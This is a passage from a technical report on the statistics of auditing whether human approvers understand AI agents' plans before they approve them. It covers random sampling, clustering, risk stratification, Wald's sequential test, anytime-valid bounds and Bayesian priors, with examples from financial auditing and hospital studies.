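An estimate needs the same number of audits whether the planned rate is 40% or 60%, because the variance is the same. The choice between 20% and 1% matters far more, because at a true rate of 20% an organisation would pass a plan requiring 59 clean audits only about twice in a million attempts. It should plan for a rate of 1% or 2% only if earlier deep audits of its own approvers, under the same standard, support a rate that low.

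## Choosing which approvals to audit

The sample sizes so far are correct only if the auditor chooses approvals at random. Fifty-eight clean audits bound the rate at 5% if they are drawn at random from all 2,000 approvals, but they may prove very little if they all come from a few approvers or from people who volunteered. An organisation that worries most about its dangerous plans may want to sample those plans more heavily, but the result then bounds a different rate.

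### The list of approvals

A sample supports conclusions only about the list it came from. The AICPA guide gives the example of an auditor who draws payment vouchers from a filing cabinet. If somebody has removed vouchers, the conclusion covers only those that remain. An approval log can also omit approvals, such as those given by email or through an emergency procedure, and sampling the log will never reveal them. To test whether a company bills all its shipments, the guide recommends sampling shipments rather than bills. Similarly, the organisation should take the record of plans its systems carried out and look for a logged approval for each one.

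Standing permissions can leave a larger gap. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run shell commands without asking, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. If approvers can tell the software to accept every plan of a certain type, those plans never reach a person. The organisation must either put those plans on the list or state that its bound excludes them.

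If an approver accepts ten plans with one click, the log should show ten approvals, because the approver may have understood some plans and not others. Logging them separately also saves work, since the auditor then has to examine only the sampled plan and not the whole batch.

### Drawing at random

The simplest method is to number the approvals and have a computer pick some at random. Auditors also use *systematic selection*, which takes items at a fixed interval, such as every 34th, from a random starting point. This works unless the list has a pattern that matches the interval. The AICPA guide describes a payroll listed by construction crew, each with a leader and nine workers, where taking every tenth name gives either all the leaders or none. In an approval log sorted by approver and then by date, taking every 50th entry would pick the same position in each of the 40 approvers' quarters,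 perhaps the last plan before the deadline.

The guide rules out *haphazard* selection for statistical purposes. An auditor who pulls files from a drawer without any conscious preference may get a fair sample, but nobody can calculate the probability of getting it. Selecting whole days is also weak, because approvals from one day may share a cause, such as a deadline that left no time to read. Three days' worth of vouchers is a sample of three out of 250 working days, however many vouchers it contains.

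A deep audit should follow the approval within a day or two, so auditors have to start selecting approvals before the quarter's list is complete. The AICPA guide suggests estimating the final number of items. For example, an auditor who has 10,000 invoices in October and expects another 2,500 would draw from the numbers 1 to 12,500 and wait for the later invoices to appear. If the estimate is too low, the last invoices have no chance of selection. The software could avoid the need for an estimate by selecting each approval for audit with a probability of 4% just after the approver gives it. With 2,000 approvals a quarter, this would produce about 80 audits on average, and fewer than the necessary 58 in less than 1% of quarters. Approvers also couldn't predict when they would be audited. If they knew that everybody gets two audits a quarter, they could relax after the second.

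### Why a few bad approvers do not spoil a random sample

Suppose that exactly 100 of the 2,000 approvals were given without understanding. There might be two or three from each approver, or all 100 might come from two approvers who read nothing. Both cases need the same sample size if the audit uses a simple random sample of all 2,000 approvals, because the chance of finding a failure then depends only on how many there are.

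The chance of 58 clean audits is 4.9% whichever 100 approvals were given without understanding, because the number of ways to draw 58 approvals that avoid those 100 is always the same. The hypergeometric formula requires no assumptions about how people behave. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) make the same point about company accounts in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*. The errors in the books are unknown but already fixed, so the only randomness comes from the auditor's selection.

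The guarantee covers only these 2,000 approvals. If the organisation wants to predict how newly hired approvers will do, its 40 current approvers become a sample of people, and differences between them matter a great deal.

### When grouping does matter

Grouping matters when the auditor chooses people first and approvals second. Suppose the auditor draws ten of the 40 approvers at random and audits six approvals from each. If two approvers rubber-stamp everything, there is a 56% chance that the ten include neither of them. All 60 audits will then be clean, although the true rate of approvals given without understanding is 5%.

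Statisticians measure this with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, which describes how alike the verdicts on one person's approvals are. It is zero if every approver has the same rate, and one if each approver either understands every plan or understands none. From it they calculate the *design effect*, which *Sampling strategies to measure the prevalence of common recurrent infections* defines as the factor by which a sample must grow to allow for grouping. For *m* audits per approver,

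design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With six audits each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, so the 60 audits provide as much information as 24 randomly chosen ones.

| Approvers | Audits of each | Design effect | Equivalent random audits | Upper bound if all 60 are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 1.3 | 46 | 6.3% |
| 20 | 3 | 1.6 | 38 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 6 | 2.5 | 24 | 11.7% |
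| 6 | 10 | 3.7 | 16 | 16.9% |

These bounds are approximate, because the design effect describes the spread of an estimate rather than the chance that every audit comes back clean. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* (Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues, 2013) uses a fuller model, in which each worker's error rate comes from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between zero and one. Under that model, 60 clean audits spread across ten approvers give a bound of 8.7% instead of 11.7%. Both figures depend on knowing the correlation. Without an assumption about it, the clean audits cannot rule out that nine of the 40 approvers (22.5%) rubber-stamp everything.

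Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues were planning checks on community health workers in Rwanda, who record facts about the households they visit. A random sample of 20 households could distinguish an area with 5% of records wrong from one with 25% wrong, with at most a 10% risk of error each way. But the households were far apart, so it was cheaper to pick a few workers and check several households for each. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 between records from the same worker, this required 36 households from four workers, 45 from three, or 136 from two. The last plan was impossible because it required 68 households per worker, and each worker had only 40 to 60.

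More audits of the same people eventually stop helping. The researchers calculate the minimum number of workers by multiplying the correlation by the size of the simple random sample. For a 5% limit and a correlation of 0.3, that is 0.3 × 59 = 17.7, so the sample would need at least 18 approvers.

A correlation of 0.3 is plausible but slightly cautious. Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues cite 0.28 for the quality of nurses' communication and a median of 0.2 for measures of care in health facilities. They also warn against estimating the correlation from a few people. In their simulations with four workers and a true correlation of 0.1, the average estimate was only 0.036 or 0.065, depending on the error rate. Using such a low estimate to plan the next sample would make that sample too small.

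The health programme accepted grouping to save travel. An organisation whose audits take a day each, whoever the approver is, gains little from grouping, so it should draw at random from all 2,000 approvals. A sample of 60 will include about 31 of the 40 approvers.

### A separate bound for each approver

A manager may also want to know that each approver is under 5%. For someone with 50 approvals, a rate above 5% means at least three uncomprehended ones. To rule out three at 95% confidence, the auditor needs 31 clean audits, because

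(19 × 18 × 17) / (50 × 49 × 48) = 4.9%.

For 40 approvers that comes to 1,240 audits. The higher figure of 39 audits each, from the plant inspectors' table, rules out two approvals given without understanding, or 4%. Even with 1,240 audits, if every approver had given exactly three such approvals, about two of the 40 approvers would pass by luck.

A more modest aim, checking all 40 people for gross failure, would take 200 audits, or five each. Five clean audits rule out that a person approved half or more of their plans without understanding them. Two audits each are nearly worthless for judging individuals, since two clean results are compatible with up to 38 out of 50 approvals given without understanding.

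### Partial pooling

*Partial pooling* is a compromise between judging each approver alone and treating them all as one group. It estimates each approver's rate from their own audits and everyone else's, giving their own results more weight the more of them there are. A worked guide for Stan, a programming language for statistics, shows two ways to do this for repeated yes-or-no trials. One assumes that individual rates follow a beta distribution, and the other that their log odds follow a normal distribution. Both estimate from the data how similar the individuals' rates are.

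With the beta version, if the average rate and the correlation are known, the estimate for one approver is

(failures + *s* × average rate) / (audits + *s*), where *s* = 1/ρ − 1.

Suppose the average rate is 10% and the correlation is 0.3, so *s* is 2.33. After two audits, an approver who failed both gets an estimate of 52% instead of 100%, one who failed one gets 28% instead of 50%, and one who passed both gets 5% instead of 0%. If the correlation were only 0.05, approvers would differ much less, and failing both audits would raise an approver's estimate only to 19%.

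The method assumes that, before seeing any results, the organisation has no reason to expect one approver to do worse than another. *Aspirin*, which applies the same method to six studies of aspirin use after heart attacks, calls this assumption exchangeability. It notes that the method gains precision but introduces some bias, because it moves every estimate towards the common average. If ten of the approvers are new contractors, the assumption fails, and the organisation should model them as a separate group.

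A more awkward problem is that partial pooling can hide the worst approvers. If 38 approvers are careful and two read nothing, a model based on a smooth spread of ability will pull the estimates for those two towards the average, even though they are the people the manager most needs to find. Partial pooling is a good way to decide whom to audit next, but its intervals depend on the model, so they should not replace the bound from a random sample, and a pooled estimate is poor grounds for penalising anyone.

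### When some plans matter more

Suppose 100 of the 2,000 plans, or 5%, could do serious damage if they went wrong. Approvers could understand every routine plan and none of the dangerous ones, and the organisation would still meet its tolerable rate.

One answer is to *stratify*, or divide the approvals into groups by risk and sample each group separately. Forty-five clean audits bound the rate at 5% among the 100 dangerous plans, and 58 do so among the other 1,900. Together, the 103 audits also bound the overall rate at 5%. If a handful of plans could each ruin the organisation, it should audit every plan in that handful. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting any sampling risk. The AICPA guide describes an auditor who checks each of five large purchases, worth $1.6 million in total, before deciding whether to sample the 400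 small ones, which total $400,000.

The other answer is to select plans in proportion to their consequences. Financial auditors call this *monetary-unit sampling* or *probability-proportional-to-size sampling*. They draw dollars at random instead of transactions, then examine the transaction that contains each selected dollar, so a $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 one. Similarly, election auditors can select batches of ballots in proportion to the largest error each could contain, according to *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009).

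For approvals, the loss if the plan goes wrong takes the place of the dollar value. Suppose this loss is $190,000 for each dangerous plan and $10,000 for every other plan. The total at stake is $38 million, half of it in the dangerous plans, so if 60 of those dollars are picked at random, about 30 will fall in dangerous plans. If two fall in the same plan, one audit covers both. If every audit finds that the approver understood the plan, the organisation can say with 95% confidence that plans approved without understanding account for at most 5% of the money at stake, or $1.9 million.

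That is a statement about money. The AICPA guide notes that when auditors use this method to test a control, it gives the dollar amount of the transactions with deviations and not the rate of deviation. The three designs leave different things open when every audit is clean:

| Design | Audits | Dangerous plans that could still be uncomprehended | Highest overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 58 | 99 of 100 | under 5% |
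| Stratified by risk | 45 + 58 | 4 of 100 | under 5% |
| Proportional to consequence | up to 60 | 9 of 100 | 9.3% |

The third design protects against disaster much better than the first for about the same work. But it could miss 185 routine plans that were approved without understanding, so its bound on the overall rate is much higher.

Rating each plan's consequences is the hard part. Anthropic graded harmful actions by its coding agent from 0, for a fully reversible action on local files, to 10, for irreversible harm across a company, with 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Such a scale is useful for sorting plans into groups, but it would be misleading as a sampling weight, because irreversible harm across a company is far more than ten-sevenths as bad as losing some rows, and a plan graded 0 could never be selected. Someone other than the approver also has to grade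 the plans before the sample is drawn. For most organisations, two or three risk groups work better, since people can agree that a plan is dangerous without agreeing on how much harm it could do. Selecting plans in proportion to their consequences suits those with a natural scale, such as purchases.

### Recovering the overall rate

If an audit oversamples dangerous plans, dividing failures by audits gives the wrong overall rate. In a stratified sample, the organisation should calculate each group's failure rate and weight it by the group's share of all approvals. Suppose dangerous plans make up 5% of approvals, and audits find failures in nine of 45 dangerous plans and one of 58 others. The weighted estimate is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1.7%, or 2.6%, whereas dividing ten failures by 103 audits gives 9.7%.

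For proportional selection, each failure needs its own weight. Shekhar and colleagues divide the weight an item has in the quantity of interest by the probability of drawing it. For the overall rate, each approval counts for 1/2,000. A random dollar falls in a given dangerous plan with probability 1/200, so a failure there has a weight of 200/2,000, or 0.1. It falls in a given ordinary plan with probability 1/3,800, which gives a weight of 1.9. If three dangerous plans and one ordinary plan fail in 60 draws, the estimated rubber-stamping rate is

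(3 × 0.1 + 1 × 1.9) / 60 = 3.7%.

Most of that figure comes from one audit. Because the weights are so uneven, one more failure on an ordinary plan would add more than three percentage points. The table of exact bounds no longer applies, because it assumes all failures count equally. Shekhar and colleagues construct valid intervals for weighted samples, but an organisation that mainly wants the overall rate should draw a simple random sample.

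### Audits that nobody can complete

Some audits will be impossible to complete, for example because the approver has left. Like GAO, the PCAOB standard and the AICPA guide ordinarily count such items as deviations unless an alternative test is possible. For a deep audit, the alternative might be to check detailed notes that the approver wrote when approving the plan.

The rule for counting missing audits can matter more than the sample size. Suppose three of 60 audits are not completed and the other 57 are clean. If the organisation ignores the missing three, its upper bound is 5.1%. If it counts them as failures, the bound is 12.5%. The true share may well be closer to the lower figure, but only the higher one is safe if people avoid audits of plans they did not read. Auditors also have to consider why an audit is missing, and several refusals from one department would be worth investigating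 in their own right.

If a selected number turns out to be a test entry in the log rather than an approval, the organisation could replace it with the next number in the original random order. The AICPA guide lets auditors do this for a voucher if they have good evidence that the company properly cancelled it.

### Changes between and within quarters

A bound applies to the period the sample came from. The PCAOB standard says that selection should ideally cover the whole period under audit. Even then, an average can hide a change during the period. If the organisation installed a new planning system halfway through the quarter and the rubber-stamping rate rose from 1% to 9%, the average would be 5%, but the next quarter would start at 9%. The AICPA guide lets auditors choose between one sample for the whole period and separate samples before and after such a change. If each half of the period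 has 1,000 approvals, a separate 5% bound for each half takes 57 clean audits, or 114 in total.

Habits can change within a quarter. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code users with a standing rule for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, or 13 points a quarter at that pace. This is a different measure from the rubber-stamping rate, but it suggests that last quarter's result may already be out of date.

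Small samples are also poor at detecting drift. Finding no failures in 60 audits one quarter and four in 60 the next does not establish that the failure rate has risen. If the rate had not changed, four failures would all fall in the second quarter about 6% of the time. The organisation should still look into the four failures, but it should not announce a trend.

### How audits change behaviour

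People behave differently when they know someone is checking. The best measurements of this *Hawthorne effect* come from hospitals, where observers record whether staff clean their hands when they should. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared open and secret observers in a Taiwanese hospital. The open observers were mostly nurses, and the secret ones were mostly medical students on placement. In 3,047 pairs of observations, matched for department, occupation, place and time, staff cleaned their hands 78% of the time in front of open observers and 55% in front of secret ones.

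The effect also distorted comparisons. Nurses did much better than physicians under open observation (84% against 68%) but slightly worse under secret observation (54% against 57%). Similarly, departments with low measured rubber-stamping rates might be the ones that change their behavior most when they know they are being audited.

Other hospitals have found gaps of a similar size. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that compliance in São Paulo was 65% with human observers present and 40% when only sensors were recording. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, used dispensers that logged each use in a German intensive care unit. Compliance was 70% under observation and an estimated 53% at other times. However, they counted 3.9 uses per patient per hour with an observer and 2.6 without, which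 would put the unobserved rate nearer 47%. Use returned to its usual level as soon as the observer left. Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, also found that the effect was short-lived.

The hospital staff could see when someone was watching, but when deep audits are assigned by lottery, an approver reading a plan does not know whether an audit will follow. Audited and unaudited approvals therefore get the same care, and the sample is representative of all 2,000. This no longer holds if approvers learn of an audit beforehand or know they are exempt for a while after one.

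However, the sample measures the rate in a quarter with audits, and the rate without them could be much higher. In the Taiwanese hospital, staff missed 22% of occasions under open observation and 45% under secret observation, about twice as many. If deep audits had the same effect on approvers, a measured rate of 5% would correspond to about 10% without audits. Nobody knows whether the effect on approvers would be larger or smaller. People can be careless even when they know about an evaluation, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment were.

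To estimate how often people approve plans without understanding them when they don't expect an audit, the organisation could draw its first sample from approvals that people gave before they knew the programme existed. It can do this only once, and some approvers will have forgotten plans they once understood. Later it could vary the chance of audit, for example by telling some randomly chosen approvers that it is 2% per plan and others that it is 10%, and compare the results. If the organisation only wants approvers to understand their plans, the change in behaviour that audits cause is welcome, but it has to keep auditing to preserve it. A department that has never been audited, or no longer is, cannot rely on a bound measured under audit.

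## Reaching a decision with fewer audits by stopping early or using earlier evidence

An organisation can often decide with fewer deep audits if it uses early results to determine whether to continue, or if it counts evidence from earlier quarters. The fixed plan requires 181 audits and permits four failures, so an organisation whose first 72 audits are all clean still has 109 to do. A plan that allows early stopping would let it pass after those 72 with the same protection. But the stopping rule has to account for checking the results repeatedly, and earlier evidence helps only if it still applies.

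### Auditing in two stages

The office retailer whose delivery notes were all signed passed the first stage of a two-stage plan. ISO recommends such plans where inspection is costly or where the delay of a possible second sample does not matter. The idea dates from Dodge and Romig's work in the 1920s. According to *Sequential Analysis*, an encyclopedia article, they took a second sample only if the first was inconclusive.

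In another of ISO's examples, an auditor checks whether a steel retailer has valued its raw materials correctly. The auditor tolerates errors in 5% of items, wants 90% confidence and has a moderate level of trust in the retailer. The auditor first checks 52 items. The inventory passes if there are no errors and fails if there are seven or more. If there are one to six, the auditor checks another 185 items and passes the inventory if the two samples contain at most 11 errors in total. The auditor finds four errors in the first sample and seven in the second, so the inventory just passes.

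Very good and very bad inventories usually need only the first sample. If 20% of the items were wrong, the auditor would need the second sample about 8% of the time and would check 67 items on average. If 5% were wrong, the auditor would need it 92% of the time and would check an average of 221 items.

ISO publishes an average for a different example, a purchase of screws with a 3% tolerance and 80% confidence. The first sample has 63 screws and the second has 228. The buyer needs the second sample 43% of the time, so the expected total is 63 + 0.43 × 228, or about 162 screws. This average weights each possible defect rate by how plausible it seemed beforehand, so a buyer facing one particular rate may need many more or many fewer.

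The *trust* level supplies those weights. Low trust is for populations with no track record or a bad one. Middling trust requires weak evidence of good performance or strong evidence of in-between performance, and high trust requires strong evidence of good performance. For a 5% tolerance and 70% confidence, the plans are:

| Trust | First sample | Second sample | Failures allowed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
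| Low | 36 | 260 | 14 |
| Middling | 30 | 120 | 7 |
| High | 24 | 103 | 5 |

An organisation auditing its approvals for the first time has no track record, so it would have to use the low level.

ISO's confidence level is also weaker than the one the fixed plans provide. It limits both kinds of error over a wide range of true rates, but not when the true rate is close to the tolerance. Under the 52-and-185 plan, an inventory with exactly 5% of its items wrong passes about 49% of the time, and one with 7% wrong passes 11% of the time. The chance of passing drops to 5% only at a true rate of about 8%. In return, an inventory with 3% wrong passes about 95% of the time. This may suit an auditor who wants to avoid both errors equally, but not an organisation that wants to state that its rubber-stamping rate is below 5%.

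That organisation can design a stricter two-stage plan. For example, it could do 65 audits, pass if all are clean and fail if two or more are failures. After exactly one failure it would do 42 more audits and pass only if those were all clean. At a true rate of 5%, the chance of passing at either stage is

0.95^65 + 65 × 0.05 × 0.95^64 × 0.95^42 = 3.6% + 1.4% = 5.0%.

If 1% of approvals are given without understanding, the two-stage plan passes the organisation 74% of the time and takes 79 audits on average. The fixed plan, which allows one failure in 93 audits, passes it 76% of the time, so the two-stage plan saves only 14 audits on average. The two-stage plan keeps its 95% confidence because the organisation chose the second stage in advance. Extending a sample only after it fails would lower that confidence.

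### Wald's test

The logical extension is to decide after every audit whether to stop. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces this idea to the Second World War, when Friedman and W. Allen Wallis worked for the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. A decision problem they met there led Abraham Wald to develop the *sequential probability ratio test*, which he published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

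The organisation picks a good rate and a bad one, here 1% and 5%, and the risk it will accept of misjudging each, here 5%. After each audit it asks how much more probable the results so far would be at the bad rate than at the good one. A failure is five times as probable at 5% as at 1%, and a clean audit is 0.95/0.99, or 0.96 times, as probable. After *k* failures in *n* audits the ratio is therefore

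*R* = 5^*k* × (0.95/0.99)^(*n* − *k*).

The organisation passes as soon as *R* falls to 0.05/0.95 (1/19) and fails as soon as *R* reaches 0.95/0.05 (19). Between those limits, it does another audit.

The limits work because any series of results that ends in a pass is at most 1/19 as likely at the bad rate as at the good one. The total chance of passing is the sum over all such series, so it is also at most 1/19 as high at the bad rate as at the good one. The same argument in reverse bounds the chance of failing at the good rate.

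With no failures, *R* falls below 1/19 after 72 audits, because log 19 / log(0.99/0.95) is 71.4. Each failure cancels about 39 clean audits, so an organisation with one failure passes after 112 audits if the other 111 are clean. An organisation fails if it has two failures within the first eight audits. After that, it takes more failures, such as three within the first 48 audits or four within the first 88.

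Wald also found a way to approximate the average number of audits. On a logarithmic scale, a failure adds 1.609 to *R* and a clean audit subtracts 0.041. At a true rate of 1%, the average change per audit is

0.01 × 1.609 − 0.99 × 0.041 = −0.0247.

The limits are 2.944 and −2.944. If the test passes the organisation 95% of the time and fails it 5% of the time, the average end point is −2.65. Dividing this by the average change per audit gives about 107 audits. The same calculation for a true rate of 5% gives about 64. Both are well below the 181 audits that the fixed plan uses for similar protection.

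These approximations are somewhat too low because they assume the test stops exactly at a limit, but a failure moves *R* so far that it usually overshoots 19. The exact averages are about 113 and 79. The fixed plan can also stop early, at the fifth failure, because it cannot pass anyone after that. The last column of the table allows for this.

| True rate | Chance of passing Wald's test | Average audits, Wald's test | Average audits, 181-audit plan stopped at a fifth failure |
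|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 72 | 181 |
| 1% | 97% | 113 | 180 |
| 2.5% | 54% | 158 | 156 |
| 5% | 5% | 79 | 99 |
| 20% | almost 0% | 13 | 25 |
| 50% | almost 0% | 4 | 10 |

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error risks at least as low needs fewer audits on average at either of the two chosen rates. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, derive precise bounds on the average saving for an idealised version where evidence arrives continuously instead of one audit at a time.

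Stopping early may not save any audits if the true rate lies between the two rates. At a true rate of 2.5%, the evidence favours neither rate on average, and some runs take far more than 181 audits. An organisation with a limited budget can set a maximum number of audits and treat reaching it as a fail. This makes the test harder to pass at every true rate, so it does not weaken the protection at 5%.

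### What can go wrong with early stopping

Failing Wald's test does not prove that the rate is above 5%. The test limits how often it fails an organisation with a rate of 1%, but it fails most organisations with a rate of 4%. If the rate were 5%, at least two failures would occur in the first eight audits 5.7% of the time. As with the fixed plans, an organisation that fails the test should report that it has not shown its rate to be acceptable.

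With a specificity of 0.95, false failures would let a faultless organisation pass only about 5% of the time, as under the all-clean plan, so a failure should count only after a second audit confirms it.

Early stopping can also shorten the period that the result covers. If auditors sample approvals throughout the quarter and stop in the tenth week, the last three weeks go unsampled. One solution is to interview every sampled approver within a day or two of the approval, then have assessors score the recordings in random order after the quarter ends. Stopping early would then save scoring time but not interview time. An early fail is less of a problem, because the organisation can start fixing the problem immediately.

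*Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, published by the British standards body BSI, is mainly for continuing processes. Its plans can be used on a single lot if the lot is large and the expected share of nonconforming items is well below 10%. The quarter's 2,000 approvals are a large lot, but the planning values of 20% to 60% are far above that limit. At such rates, the organisation should treat Wald's test, which usually ends within a few weeks, as a quick check for serious trouble.

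### Why repeated checks break an ordinary bound

The 95% confidence level of the usual bound applies to a single calculation at a sample size chosen beforehand. An organisation that recalculates the bound after each audit has another chance to be misled each time, and if it stops at the first favourable result, no further audits will correct any error.

Testing after every audit quickly raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the true rate is exactly 5%, and after each audit the organisation tests whether the results prove a higher rate. A failure in the first audit would count as proof, as would two failures within the first seven audits or three within the first 16. Each of these results has a probability of 5% or less, but the chance that at least one of them occurs is 8% after seven audits and 10% after 16.

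False passes accumulate in the same way, so repeatedly extending a failed sample raises the probability of one to about 12%. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary test indefinitely is certain to reach a false positive eventually, because at some point the observed failure rate will, by chance, differ enough from the true rate to look like a real effect.

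### Bounds that hold at any time

*Anytime-valid* methods give a guarantee that holds however often the auditor checks the results and whenever the auditor stops. They can be understood as a bet in which the auditor starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the rubber-stamping rate is 5% or more. Each clean audit multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95, a gain of about 4%, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, which leaves a fifth.

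If the true rate is exactly 5%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1.

At any higher rate, the auditor loses money on average. Someone who starts with $1 in a fair or losing game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20 (Ville's inequality). So if the auditor reaches $20, the organisation can conclude with 95% confidence that its rate is below 5%, even if the auditor checked the balance after every audit. Statisticians call such a balance an *e-process*.

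This takes 73 clean audits, or 113 if one is a failure. The multipliers are the reciprocals of those in Wald's test, but the organisation does not have to commit to a point at which it fails. It can stop when an expert goes on leave and resume later with the same set of approvals without affecting its guarantee.

This strategy needs 14 more clean audits than the minimum of 59. The auditor could avoid the extra audits by betting everything on a rate of zero, which is equivalent to the all-clean fixed plan. Each clean audit would then multiply the money by 1/0.95, so it would reach $20 after 59 clean audits, but a single failure would leave nothing.

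A separate bet can show that the rate is too high. An organisation that expects serious rubber-stamping might bet on a rate of 30%. Each failure would then multiply its money by six, and each clean audit would multiply it by 0.74. Two failures in the first three audits, or three in the first ten, would bring the balance to at least $20 and show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 5%. Under the ordinary test, three failures in 16 audits are enough, but that test does not account for checking the result after every audit.

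### Choosing the next audit from earlier results

Zhou and colleagues go further and choose each case based on the results so far. People who test AI systems often assemble only 10 to 50 cases, look for weaknesses as they go and stop when they think they have seen enough. The researchers wanted to know what testers can prove with such a search.

In their method, the auditor bets against two competing claims. The first is that the system has no weak spot, meaning no subgroup that makes up at least 5% of cases and has an accuracy below a chosen threshold. The second is that the auditor's search strategy will find a weak spot within a set number of cases. The auditor can reject either claim when the balance from betting against it reaches 20 times the stake.

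One of their experiments used 81 clinical notes, from which a language model had extracted facts about patients' lives, such as whether they had stable housing. Human experts had recorded the correct answers for each note in 28 categories, so there were 2,268 answers to compare. The model agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The overall figure was above the 83% threshold, but 11 of the 28 categories were below it.

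An automated auditor started with 20 random comparisons and could make up to 400. It was not given the model's accuracy in each category, so it had to learn from the text which comparisons were likely to contain errors. Over 40 runs, it concentrated on the weak categories (the rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84). Among the methods without prior knowledge of the weak categories, the one that adjusted its bets as it learned and allowed for a slow start detected the problem most often and after the fewest comparisons.

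In a separate experiment with simulated errors in science questions, an auditor who knew the weak spot from the start could prove it after 15 to 25 cases. This suggests that knowing in advance where to look can save many audits.

An organisation could search its approvals in the same way, following up suspicions about a department or a type of plan. Such a search can prove that some sizeable group of approvals has too much rubber-stamping, but it cannot bound *p*. Bounding *p* still takes a random sample, though the organisation can stop sampling at any time.

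Passing a search is weaker evidence than failing one. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance at certifying a pass before the auditor has used up the agreed number of cases (40 in the clinical experiment). Even then, a pass shows only that the auditor's strategy did not keep finding weak spots. A poor auditor would pass almost any system, and Zhou and colleagues warn against treating a pass as proof that the system is sound.

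### Counting earlier audits as evidence

So far, each quarter's calculation has used no earlier evidence. In *Priors in a Bayesian audit* (2021), Wetzels argues that financial auditors usually know something beforehand, for example from last year's audit or from the company's controls. Bayesian statistics lets them express this knowledge as a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible rates, which they then update with the sample.

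Beta distributions with parameters 1 and *b* are convenient priors for the rate of rubber-stamping. Under such a prior, the probability that the rate is above 5% is 0.95^*b*, and each clean audit adds one to *b*. The organisation passes when this probability is at most 5%, which requires *b* to be at least 59.

A *flat prior*, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, has *b* = 1, so it requires 58 clean audits, almost the same as the classical plan. A prior with *b* = 20 is equivalent to about 20 earlier clean audits and requires only 39 more.

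| Prior | Probability of a rate above 5% before any audits | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flat (*b* = 1) | 95% | 58 |
| *b* = 20 | 36% | 39 |
| *b* = 40 | 13% | 19 |
| *b* = 59 | 4.8% | 0 |

Fewer audits are needed only because the earlier evidence replaces some of them. The result also differs in meaning from an ordinary confidence level. The organisation can say that, given the prior, there is a 95% probability that its rate is below 5%, which is what many managers wrongly believe an ordinary confidence level means. *The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence* describes this kind of statement as closer to what audit standards call for.

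The organisation gives up the guarantee for every possible true rate. If the rate were exactly 5%, 39 audits in a row would be clean 13.5% of the time, so the organisation would pass more than twice as often as the classical plan allows. No prior can avoid this, because in a large set of approvals, any rule that lets an organisation pass after fewer than 59 clean audits will pass a 5% rate more than 5% of the time.

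The difference matters most when auditors stop early. *Planning*, a chapter of an online guide to audit sampling, notes that a Bayesian auditor can check the evidence after each item without fixing the sample size in advance. That is correct for the Bayesian probability, which depends only on the prior and the results. But if an organisation with a true rate of 5% monitored this probability from a flat prior, it would have about a 12% chance of passing by its 180th audit, similar to the chance if it kept checking an ordinary bound. Auditors who want to stop early and still limit that chance to 5% need Wald's test or an anytime-valid bet.

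### Objections to priors

The organisation under audit may supply the prior, and it has a reason to be optimistic. As the table shows, a manager who persuaded the auditor to accept *b* = 59 would pass without a single audit. Even an honest prior may be out of date. If the organisation has installed a new planning system, or if its approvers have got used to clicking "yes", last quarter's clean audits reflect conditions that no longer exist. Wetzels offers five methods for building a prior but accepts that choosing a suitable one can be difficult, because the choice depends on the details of each audit.

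Restricting where priors come from partly answers this objection. Someone independent of the approvers should set the prior before the sample is drawn, using only earlier deep audits under the same standard of comprehension, not managers' impressions. The organisation should also report the result with a flat prior, so readers can see how much of the conclusion comes from this quarter's audits.

An organisation can also give old results less weight. RDocumentation's *jfa*, a guide to audit-sampling software, describes an option to count an earlier sample at a fraction of its size. If last quarter's 60 audits were all clean and the organisation counts each as a third of an audit, starting from a flat prior, it needs 38 clean audits this quarter. However, the fraction is a guess, and the organisation can choose it to suit itself, as it could with any other prior.

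A *normalized power prior* removes some of that discretion by letting the current results determine the discount. Derks, Mensink and colleagues (2025) report in *Practical Benefits of Discounting Historical Audit Samples using Normalized Power Priors* that this makes audits more efficient over time. Suppose last quarter had 60 clean audits, but three of this quarter's first ten are failures. Starting from a flat prior, these new results are about 48 times as probable if the old audits count for nothing as if they count in full, so last quarter's audits would get little weight. A smaller deterioration would be harder to notice, because at a new failure rate of 6%, ten audits would all be clean 54% of the time.

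A different approach, in *Design and analysis of shortest two-sided confidence intervals for a probability* (Göb and Lurz, 2014), uses a prior to shorten intervals at the rates that seem likely but keeps the classical guarantee of 95% confidence at every rate. Lurz (2015), in *Confidence and Prediction under Covariates and Prior Information*, explains that a wrong prior then makes the intervals longer than necessary but doesn't lower the confidence level. This is true only if the prior allows every rate from 0% to 100%. If an auditor rules out rates above 10% and the true rate is 40%, the interval will never contain the true rate, an error whose effect Lurz calls "devastating".

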